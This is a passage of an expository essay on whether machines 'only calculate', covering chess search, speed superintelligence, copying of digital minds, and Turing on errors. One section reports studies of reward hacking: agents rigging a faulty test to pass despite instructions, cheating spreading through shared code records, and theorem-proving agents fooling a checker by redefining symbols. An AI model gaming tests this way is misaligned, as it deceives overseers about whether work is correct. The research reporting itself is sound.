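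No chess computer could examine every possible line of play. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) explains that if each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. In three minutes, Deep Blue could follow every line for about twelve moves, counting both sides' moves. Strong human players can calculate further along the lines that matter, so Deep Blue's team made it search forcing lines more deeply than others.

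Deep Blue therefore won with speed and a good deal of chess knowledge. Scaruffi could reply that the knowledge came from the programmers and the grandmasters who advised them. That would be a fair point about Deep Blue, but some later programs have taught themselves. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a neural network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The network started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games.

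Elo ratings predict scores from the gap between two players, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Braun's network reached a rating of 2,925 with 1,000 searches per move, each of which examines roughly one new position. The highest rating any person had achieved by 2021 was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, but the 43-point difference means little because Braun measured the network against the chess program Stockfish, not against people. Kasparov, at three positions a second, would examine 540 positions in three minutes. The network seems to play at about the level of a top grandmaster while examining about as many positions, so by Scaruffi's test it should count as about as intelligent at chess.

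If we count the millions of multiplications in each of the network's evaluations, we should also count the work of Kasparov's brain. The online post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. At three positions a second, that comes to more than 300 trillion operations per position. The estimate is rough, and much of that activity has nothing to do with chess, but it is far from obvious that Kasparov used less calculation than the machine.

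A more basic problem with inferring a lack of intelligence from a win by calculation is that a person with enough time and paper could follow the steps of any program, including a superintelligent one. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in a three-minute search. A person working through the same positions at three a second would need about 240 years to choose one move, but could in principle do it. Turing carried out a chess program by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. If "only speed" means that a person could follow the same steps more slowly, then every possible program has only speed, and the phrase doesn't distinguish intelligent programs from others.

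Scaruffi's clock is a better comparison for generality. A clock does one thing, and Deep Blue would have been just as narrow if it had needed to examine only three positions a second.

### A mind that is only faster

Scaruffi's argument seems to allow a machine with human abilities and more speed, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The simplest example is an emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description of an emulation that runs ten thousand times as fast as a brain. It could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

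*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, summarises the two other forms he distinguishes from speed superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the things they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans with the gap between humans and other animals.

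A fast mind and a group differ most on small jobs. If you need one fact from the internet, a person who works ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches, though one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

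According to Bostrom, each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind might spend a thousand subjective years designing a better one. Even without doing so, it would be superior to any individual human under almost any weighting of intellectual tasks, provided that it had access to books and data and stayed sane. It would be like a good research institute that finished several centuries of work in a day. A computer that is only faster than humans can therefore be superior to them in general if the difference in speed is large enough.

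### Why clock rates are not thinking speeds

People who expect a very large difference usually point to the hardware. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) quotes a summary of Bostrom's figures, in which neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, roughly ten million times as often. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, and light in a computer's optical links travels about a million times faster.

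A computer doesn't necessarily think ten million times as fast, because a thought takes many ticks of its clock. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the delays for a large language model on Nvidia's A100 chip. The model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least about 100 microseconds, or over a hundred thousand ticks. A typical model has about 100 layers, which run one after another, with at least two multiplications each. That adds up to about 20 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word), or 50 tokens a second.

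The chip can serve many users at once in those 20 milliseconds, but it can't produce the hundredth word of an answer before the ninety-ninth. In the comments on the post, one participant estimates that 50 tokens make about 20 words and that a fast typist produces about one word a second. By that measure, the model writes about twenty times as fast as a person. Computers multiply numbers more than ten billion times as fast as people do, so no single ratio describes the difference between human and machine speed. Newer chips will have changed the figure for writing, but someone would still have to measure the new one.

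*How smart could a superintelligence get?* is more optimistic about hardware, arguing that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person even if imitating a single neural spike needed a thousand transistor operations. That figure describes what hardware might allow, so it is compatible with the post's estimate that one design achieved 50 tokens a second. One commenter on the post thinks engineers could build a model that ran about a million times as fast as a brain by giving every connection its own circuit, but this would take hundreds of thousands of times more silicon. Another replies that signals would take too long to cross such a large chip. Chip makers also have little reason to try while they can earn more by serving many customers at once.

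In people too, the speed of the parts is a poor guide to the speed of thought. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits a second, although our senses take in about a billion. Nobody has explained why the brain needs billions of neurons to process so little information.

### How speed becomes quality

A player with more time usually uses it to look for a better move. Braun gives the example of a network that at first rates a move that wins a pawn highest. Further search reveals a dangerous reply, so the network lowers its estimate of the move and chooses a safer one. Within a fixed time limit, greater speed therefore leads to better answers.

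Braun measured this by giving the same trained network different amounts of search. The last column of the table gives the average gain per doubling.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Without search, the network plays like a decent club player. With 100,000 searches, which take an estimated five seconds or less, it plays far better than any person, using the same knowledge of chess. The last tenfold increase in searches adds 137 points, enough to score about 69% against the slower version, but the first hundred searches add almost six times as much. Braun ran up to 16 searches at once at the higher settings, which may have weakened the network's play somewhat, so the true gains there could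 be slightly larger.

Other estimates of the gain from doubling vary widely. Thompson and colleagues collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Programs also improved in other ways over those years, so it is hard to be sure how much of the gain came from computing power. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a rule for Stockfish that gives about 99 points per doubling. But in a hundred-game test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a copy of Stockfish given twice as much time as another gained only 14 points. That is too few games to measure such a small difference well, but the direction agrees with Braun's table. A participant in the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) thinks that the best programs now gain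 almost nothing.

The returns in chess probably shrink partly because, when both sides rarely make serious mistakes, most games end in a draw and a faster player has few errors left to exploit. Extra time might keep helping for longer on a problem without such a ceiling. Thompson and colleagues found the same general pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where steady improvement took exponentially more computing power. For example, ten times the power improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. In these fields, each tenfold increase in power brings roughly the same gain, so a machine a thousand times as fast as its rival would be about three such gains ahead.

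Speed can also improve a machine's knowledge permanently. Braun's network played 3.25 million games during training. At ten games a day, a person would need almost 900 years to play as many. The network searched each position and then adjusted its weights to make the moves that the search had favoured more likely. It could then find without searching some of what had previously required a search, and its later searches started from a better guess.

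Language models can also use extra time, as reasoning systems do by working through more steps before answering. Genewein and colleagues expect faster processing to remain a major advantage over people "even under diminishing returns", whether engineers use it to run one long chain of reasoning or many chains side by side. The 2026 results they treat as expensive today include a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. It is hard to describe such results as just the same answers reached sooner. But we can't tell from them how much came from longer reasoning and how much from better models. Separating the two would take a comparison like Braun's, with one model and several time limits.

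### When more time stops helping

More time helps little if a mind lacks the ideas it needs. Deep Thought 2, the prototype for Deep Blue, had no way to recognise "bishops of opposite color", where each player has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours, so neither can challenge the other. Chess players know that such endgames are often drawn even when one side is well ahead. A machine without the concept would have to discover the draw by searching dozens of moves ahead, and each extra move multiplies the work. Campbell and colleagues say they added the missing knowledge through a software patch that slowed the machine down, because the knowledge was worth more than the lost speed.

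A better method can make up for a huge difference in speed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more computing power. Running 1994 software for longer would also have helped, but each step up in strength would have taken many times as long as the one before.

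Greater speed can't solve some problems because the necessary information isn't available. Scaruffi doubts that the fastest computer could predict the score of a match between Real Madrid and Barcelona better than a drunk fan in a pub. He probably underrates statistical forecasts, but no amount of thinking the day before the match will reveal which player is going to slip.

Human history gives rough evidence of what more thinking time achieves without better ideas. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending fast machine progress, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to build a hot-air balloon, yet the first famous flight was in 1783. It concludes that a cleverer person could have made the discovery much earlier. The example also counts against relying on time alone, because many generations had the time and missed the discovery. However, very few of those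 people were thinking about flight, and a fast machine could be told to work only on that problem.

Adding more thinkers also has limits. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant uses four lists of discoveries to estimate that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. The estimate is doubtful, because such lists may include only a limited number of great discoveries however many there are. Another participant describes the same trend from laboratory experience. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and worth a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking several sheets perfectly and attaching wires in exact places. A fast mind would also use up the easy problems first and reach the hard ones sooner.

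### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly's main objection to the prediction of fast machine progress is that thinking is only part of the work. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he imagines that a machine smarter than people appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would still need a particle collider.

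A machine could run simulations instead, but Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also on The Technium, that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out. To find out whether the omission matters, someone has to compare the simulation with the real process, which takes as long as that process does. He accepts that AI will speed up science considerably but denies that discoveries will be instant.

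*Think Twice* replies that scientists could run experiments faster, use less material, run many at once and choose more useful ones. The essay describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests in a cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. A better scientist might also learn from ten experiments what a worse one learns from a thousand. As for simulations, engineers already design large bridges by calculation, because earlier generations tested the physics.

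Each of these methods reduces some kinds of waiting. Running a thousand tests at once saves years if the tests are independent, but not if each depends on the result of the one before. It also doesn't shorten any single test. If doctors want to know whether a drug is safe after ten years of use, they have to wait ten years unless they find an early sign that predicts the outcome. Choosing better experiments could save the most time, but that takes good judgment, which a merely faster mind may not have. Such a mind could make up for ordinary judgment only by planning much more.

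The essay's best historical example is the Second World War, when governments spent heavily on research and produced radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons within a few years. By the essay's guess, innovation went three or four times as fast as before the war. This shows that the pace of experiments can increase, but a factor of four is far less than the speedup implied by the essay's claim that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds. Kelly's objection is also weak for mathematics, chess and most programming, where a machine can test an idea almost immediately.

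Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the waiting matters. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, the nine years shrink to a little over three days. The year of waiting remains, so the project takes a year and three days, and the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Thinking a million times as fast would save only about three more days, and the speed-up can never exceed 10 because the waiting still takes a year. The result depends heavily on how much of the project is thinking.

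| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speed-up when thinking is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

A theorem might belong in the bottom row and a new medicine near the top. People who expect a fast machine to transform every field within weeks seem to assume that every field belongs in the bottom row.

The formula applies only if the project keeps the same experiments, though, and a fast mind could use some of its spare time to find a plan that needs fewer. Suppose the year of waiting consists of ten experiments of equal length, run one after another. Ten times as much thinking as the original plan required would take the machine about 33 days. If the extra planning cut the number of experiments to two, the waiting would fall to 73 days and the project would take about three and a half months, making it roughly 34 times as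 fast as before. If the machine still needed eight experiments, the project would be only about 11 times as fast.

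## Advantages besides speed: memory, copying and shared learning

A computer with a person's skills and speed of thought would still have some advantages, because its mind would be software that its owner could save, copy or move to another machine. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys what a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, would gain from this. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow as computers improve. Besides faster thinking and faster input and output, they include a larger memory, exact copying, the ability to change hardware, and the sharing of experience between copies. Some of these would help a machine do better work than an equally skilled person, while others would only help it do more.

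### Memory

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. A lawyer who reads a thousand-page contract may never notice that a definition on page 12 conflicts with a payment clause on page 900. A machine with the whole contract in working memory could compare the two directly. The lawyer could in principle check all of the roughly 500,000 pairs of pages, but at a minute each that would take about four years of full-time work, so in practice a larger memory improves quality. Sotala expects extra processors to help in a similar way, even when they can't speed up a single line of thought, because a mind could follow more lines at once and consider more in each decision.

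Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and they have memorised large parts of the internet. They are much worse at remembering new things. Their weights stay fixed after training, so a model keeps what it reads in a conversation only while the text is in its context or if software saves notes. An office worker knows far fewer facts but can remember last week's meeting without notes. This limitation is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

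### Copying, pausing and moving

A trained model is a file of numbers, which a computer can copy without error. If the file also contains the machine's memories, the copy starts with them. Companies already run many copies of a model at once to serve their customers. Most of the benefit is quantity, since a thousand copies of a mediocre translation model can translate more text than one copy, but no better.

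Copying can improve quality if there is a reliable way to tell good results from bad. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands or millions of slightly altered copies of itself, tests them over a long period and keeps only the improvements. A person who tries a new way of thinking has no unaltered copy to go back to. A digital mind could also replace one of its methods with a better one from a published paper, and the gains can be large. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

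A saved mind can also stop and resume. Sotala discusses a proposal to save a copy of a worker's mind when it is rested and return to that copy whenever the worker tires. This mainly adds hours of good work, but restoring an earlier state could sometimes improve judgment too. A human juror can't forget inadmissible evidence, but a machine could be restored to its state before it heard the evidence. Chatbot users do something similar when they start a new conversation to get a fresh opinion.

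Moving to better hardware adds the least. The same program on a better chip gives the same answers sooner or more cheaply. It gives better answers only if it can use the extra capacity, for instance as a larger working memory. AI Impacts notes that a supercomputer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull, so that capacity could be considerable. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a machine might move parts of itself between computers while running.

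### Sharing what one copy learns

When a surgeon finds a better technique, other surgeons have to read about it, watch it and practise. Digital minds could also write notes for each other, but identical copies could share what they learn more directly. Each copy would work out how its weights should change based on its own experience, and then all of them would apply the average change. Developers already combine adjustments from many chips in this way during training. Sotala also imagines minds that exchange whole skills as self-contained modules, so that only one of them has to learn each skill. This would require skills to be cleanly separable from the rest of a mind, and Sotala accepts that they may not be.

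Shared learning improves quality because each copy can draw on more experience than one lifetime provides. It would matter most in jobs where people learn little from their own practice. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews evidence that expertise needs practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters become good at their work, and they soon find out whether they were right. Parole officers are listed among the professions that perform poorly, which Sotala attributes largely to poor feedback. A machine that pooled the outcomes of a million parole decisions could learn from cases that no single officer would hear about, but pooling the decisions would achieve little if nobody recorded the outcomes.

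Copies of current models share lessons slowly. A lesson one copy works out in a conversation reaches the others only if it is saved to a shared file or used to train a later model. Genewein and colleagues point out that records of someone else's actions can also mislead. A video may show a driver braking but not the siren the driver heard, so a machine trained on it might brake at the wrong times.

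### Ten thousand copies of one specialist

Suppose a country needs 10,000 bridge inspectors, who use photographs and sensor readings to estimate how long each bridge will last. Sotala quotes a cost of 216,000 to 252,000 dollars to raise a child in the United States for 18 years, and says that a person usually takes two to three decades to become productive. Raising 10,000 future inspectors would therefore cost more than two billion dollars, before any professional training. In practice the country would retrain adults, but a two-year course would still take 20,000 person-years.

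Now suppose a machine with the same skill costs 500 million dollars to develop. That would be far too expensive for a single inspector, but across 10,000 copies the development cost is 50,000 dollars each, and another copy needs only a computer to run on. Genewein and colleagues estimate that an owner could multiply a workforce of artificial researchers by 20 within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

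The copies would also be easier to keep up to date. If one human inspector discovers a new kind of corrosion, a one-day course for all 10,000 inspectors takes about 40 years of working time in total, while the copies need only one update. The copies might also cooperate better. Large groups of people often struggle because each member is tempted to leave the work to others, and because people attach different meanings to the same words. Sotala argues that copies with the same goals and concepts could avoid both problems.

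On the first day, the copies could assess 10,000 bridges, but none would do it better than the original. Their assessments would improve only as they pooled what they learned, and they would learn slowly, because a prediction that a bridge will last 40 years may take 40 years to check.

### Shared blind spots

The country might instead ask all 10,000 inspectors about one important bridge and average their estimates. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone makes. If the estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two inspectors' errors is *ρ*, then *n* inspectors are worth this many independent ones:

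*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With no correlation, 10,000 inspectors are worth 10,000 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 10, and adding more inspectors cannot raise the total above 10. If the copies all give the same answer, *ρ* is 1 and they are worth one inspector. Copies of a language model usually differ somewhat because the model chooses its words partly at random, but none of them will recognise a kind of crack that the original never learned about. People share errors too, since many of them learned from the same textbooks. If their correlation were 0.02, 10,000 people would be worth about 50 independent inspectors, five times as many as the copies would be with a correlation of 0.1.

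Shared errors also matter when each inspector works alone. If a tenth of human inspectors overlook a certain kind of crack, about a tenth of the bridges that have it are in danger, whereas all of those bridges are in danger if the copied machine overlooks it.

An owner could give the copies different instructions or train them further on different kinds of bridge. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group built from one language model can gain from such differences. Human groups benefit both from dividing up work and from their members' differences, but the researchers think today's groups of AI agents benefit mostly from dividing up work. Training several machines from scratch would give more variety, but each would cost another 500 million dollars, and machines with different designs could not simply average their weight changes, as copies can.

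### How cheating spread among AI agents

Faults can also pass from one copy to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model. About 16,000 of them ran the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so they had identical weights.

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one case. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. This record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The table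 gives results for gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record with only honest work | 4% |
| Record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% |
| New problem and empty record, after an empty record earlier in the conversation | 32% |
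| New problem, with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |

The last three rows are relevant to copying an agent along with its experience. Agents that continued the same conversation kept most of the bad habit, while fresh agents given only written notes cheated hardly more often than agents that had seen no cheating (32%). Written notes lose much of what an agent has picked up, which was useful here because a perfect copy of its memory would have kept the habit too.

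Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

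These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments had no human comparison group, and people also break rules more often after seeing others get away with it, so the results don't show that copies are worse than people in this respect. They do show that the fault depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team of different models would therefore have had some members that resisted, but a team of copies may have none.

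The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which agents trying to prove theorems shared a library of all accepted proofs. One agent found that it could get past the automatic checker by redefining the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true. The fraudulent proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them, and soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A real discovery would have spread through the library in the same way.

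In such incidents, it can be hard to tell whether agents influenced one another or were already inclined to behave the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that seemed to pick up bad behaviour from a message board, but notes that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by changing what otherwise identical agents saw.

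### Energy and data

Copying a mind costs almost nothing, but running 10,000 copies takes 10,000 times as much electricity as running one. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, considers the brain a very efficient computer and machines far less efficient, according to Founders at the University of Cambridge's *Community Insights*. Genewein and colleagues agree that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. The cost of electricity limits how many copies an owner can run, but it doesn't make any of them less able.

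Machines' need for large amounts of data is a more serious weakness. Braun's chess network needed millions of games to reach the level of a top grandmaster, who will have played a tiny fraction of that number. Sotala's later paper treats intelligence as the ability to learn from few observations which actions will work. By that standard, a machine that needs a million examples is less intelligent than an apprentice who needs twenty, even if they end up equally skilled. Copying makes up for much of this, because only one machine has to learn from the million examples. But it can't help when too few examples exist, as with a new disease that only thirty people have had.

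Developers could run into a similar shortage, because their models are growing faster than the supply of new text. Genewein and colleagues say that simulations and model-generated data might fill the gap, but that it is unclear how far developers can train new models on generated data. A simulation of the new disease, for example, would be only as good as what doctors had learned from those thirty patients.

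### Lawrence's case for narrow communication

Lawrence also argues that one of the machine's supposed advantages, its ability to exchange information quickly, may leave it with a shallower understanding. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence estimates that a person performs roughly 10^18 operations a second, based on what it would take to simulate a brain, but communicates only about 100 bits a second by speaking or reading. The ratio of computing to communication is therefore about 10^16. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10^10 operations a second and could send about 10^9 bits a second, a ratio of 10. If each operation produces one bit, the computer could report a second's work in ten seconds, while a person would need more than 300 million years. An operation is not the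 same as a bit, and nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a simulation would have to include. But even if the estimate were off by a factor of a million, people would still be far less able than computers to share what they compute.

People can share almost none of what goes on in their heads, so each has to build a model of the world and of other people to get a lot of meaning from short messages. In one of Lawrence's examples, someone comes home to find their partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting in silence, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. Neither of them speaks, but when the kettle boils, she bursts into tears because she realises the other person knows her mother has died. Machines that can send each other all their knowledge have less need for such models, and so may never form them.

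*Mind and Machine Intelligence*, a talk by Lawrence, went further and claimed that a computer could not understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." Today's language models can explain the story easily. *The AI Moment*, a later presentation that draws on Lawrence's 2024 book, accepts that generative models have developed something like the shorthand that human cultures use, because training forced them to reproduce our literature and art. Lawrence may be right that a narrow channel forces people to form abstractions, but other pressures can have the same effect. A language model has to predict far more text than it could store word for word, so it has to find patterns too.

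It is harder to say whether machines can form deep abstractions that people haven't already written down. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, and they leave open whether current models exceed people only in speed and memory. But no individual from before Newton's time would have arrived at it either. The theory took many people more than two centuries of experiments and argument after Newton, so a fair test would give the machine instruments, time and many collaborators that were not all copies of itself.

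## Whether intelligence requires making errors

People who think that computers only calculate sometimes argue from the fact that computers don't make mistakes. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything intelligent makes errors.
2. Computers do not make errors.
3. So computers are not intelligent, and only calculate.

The premise that intelligence involves error is harder to dismiss than the premise that computers never err, which few people who have used a chatbot will accept. If intelligence does involve error, engineers may have to give up some of a computer's accuracy to make it intelligent. A human-level machine might then be about as fallible as a person and lack one of the advantages people expect it to have.

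### Turing on mistakes

In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thus accepted a version of the premise that intelligence requires making errors, but rejected the premise that computers must be infallible. He added that several theorems show almost exactly what he had said, but that they don't limit how much intelligence a machine can display if it isn't presented as infallible. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and Turing thought it unfair to forgive their mistakes but not a machine's.

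In his 1951 talk on machines overtaking people, Turing called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to occasionally find an entirely new method. His evidence was that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods. This evidence is weak because some people may be reliable only because they stick to routine work.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing objects to the claim that computers never err by separating "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion happens when a machine prints a false statement, even if every part is working as designed. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition have no faults and in that sense never make mistakes.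 But a faultless machine could still print "0 = 1" repeatedly. It could also draw general conclusions from past cases, as scientists do, and Turing thought any such method would sometimes give wrong results.

The argument therefore depends on using "error" in two senses. Computers rarely make errors of functioning, such as those caused by faulty wiring, but nobody thinks intelligence depends on these. Both intelligent people and computers make errors of conclusion. For example, a weather program can do every sum correctly and still forecast a dry day when it rains.

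A defender could reply that the program only produces symbols, and that the people who read them as a forecast are the ones making the mistake. Turing said that errors of conclusion arise only when the output has a meaning. But if the program can't be wrong for this reason, it can't be right either, just as a stone can't. The premise then means that computers have no beliefs, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

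### What logic requires

The theorems Turing had in mind concern questions that no program can always answer correctly. The simplest example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody claims to have a program, H, that answers this correctly for every program and every input. We can use H to build another program, D, which reads the text of a program and works as follows:

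1. D asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers "it stops", D runs for ever.
3. If H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, H is wrong whichever answer it gives, because D runs forever if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers that it runs forever. If H never answers, D waits forever, and H has still failed. The same construction works against any candidate for H, so every such program must give a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case.

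A machine can still avoid errors by not answering. A program that runs other programs and prints "it stops" whenever one does will never be wrong, but it will never report that a program runs forever. Logic therefore rules out a machine that answers every question correctly, but not one that is always right when it answers. Whether we would call such a machine intelligent depends on how often it answers.

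The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no new input has only a finite number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. We could in principle wait that long to find out whether it stops, so real machines are usually limited more by time than by logic. Turing put the number of states of the Manchester computer at about 10^50,000, which is far too many steps to wait for in practice.

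In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, some true statement of arithmetic can't be proved from those rules. The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose used this theorem to argue that no machine can equal the human mind. They argue that if a machine proves only what follows from one such set of rules, a person can see that the unprovable statement is true, and so can do something the machine can't. They say this holds for every machine.

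Turing had answered this kind of argument in 1950. He pointed out that although each machine has limits, people who use the argument only assert, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine gives one. Someone who catches out a machine has beaten only that machine, since another may be able to answer the question. He accepted that some people might outdo any particular machine, but thought another machine might then outdo them.

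The person also can't simply see that the statement is true, because it is sure to be true only if the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody can tell whether they are by looking at a program with millions of lines. Nor does the argument apply to a machine that sometimes contradicts itself, as mathematicians do. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have found only one unusual kind of question on which people do better, which wouldn't show that people are better in general.

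### What limited time and data require

Most everyday errors are unrelated to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. People use heuristics, which are sometimes wrong, because a method that is always right would take too long or need information they don't have. Chess programs use heuristics for the same reason, and the formula that Deep Blue used to score positions was sometimes wrong.

*The Mistakes Are the Intelligence*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, tells a story about Alexander Grothendieck, a mathematician known for very deep and general ideas. During a talk about prime numbers, somebody supposedly asked him to name one, and he said 57, which is 3 × 19. A good school student could have corrected him but couldn't have done his mathematics. The post argues that computers have always been good at following rules reliably, and that we hire people for their heuristics. Language models are built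 on heuristics too, so a silly mistake doesn't show that they are stupid.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls mistakes that come from a useful method "good errors." A child who says "gived" has learned how English forms the past tense and has applied the rule to an irregular verb. If she only repeated words she had heard, she would avoid the mistake, but she couldn't put a new verb into the past tense.

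Statisticians have a formula for this trade-off. If a method makes a numerical prediction, then

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method had used a different sample of data. Noise is the variation in the outcome itself, which no method can predict from the available information.

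Suppose a baker opens a second shop and wants to forecast how many loaves it will sell next Saturday. The true average is 100, which the baker doesn't know, and sales have a standard deviation of 20, so the noise is 20² = 400. The baker has records of only two Saturdays. Their average is an unbiased forecast, but its variance is 400 / 2 = 200, since both days might have been unusually busy. As a rule of thumb, the baker could forecast halfway between that average and 90, the usual figure at the first shop. This forecast is too low by 5 on average, but it depends half as much on the two Saturdays, which cuts the variance to a quarter, or 50.

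| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 Saturdays | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Rule of thumb, 2 Saturdays | 25 | 50 | 400 | 475 |
| Average of 100 Saturdays | 0 | 4 | 400 | 404 |
| Rule of thumb, 100 Saturdays | 25 | 1 | 400 | 426 |

Although the rule of thumb is wrong on average, it does better with two Saturdays of data, but it does worse with a hundred. Its advantage also depends on the shops being similar. If the first shop usually sold only 50 loaves, the squared bias would be 625 and the total 1,075, far worse than ignoring that shop. So a biased method can be the intelligent choice when data are scarce, provided that the bias suits the situation. And since no forecast can score below 400, any machine that has to name a figure will usually be somewhat wrong.

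### What learning requires

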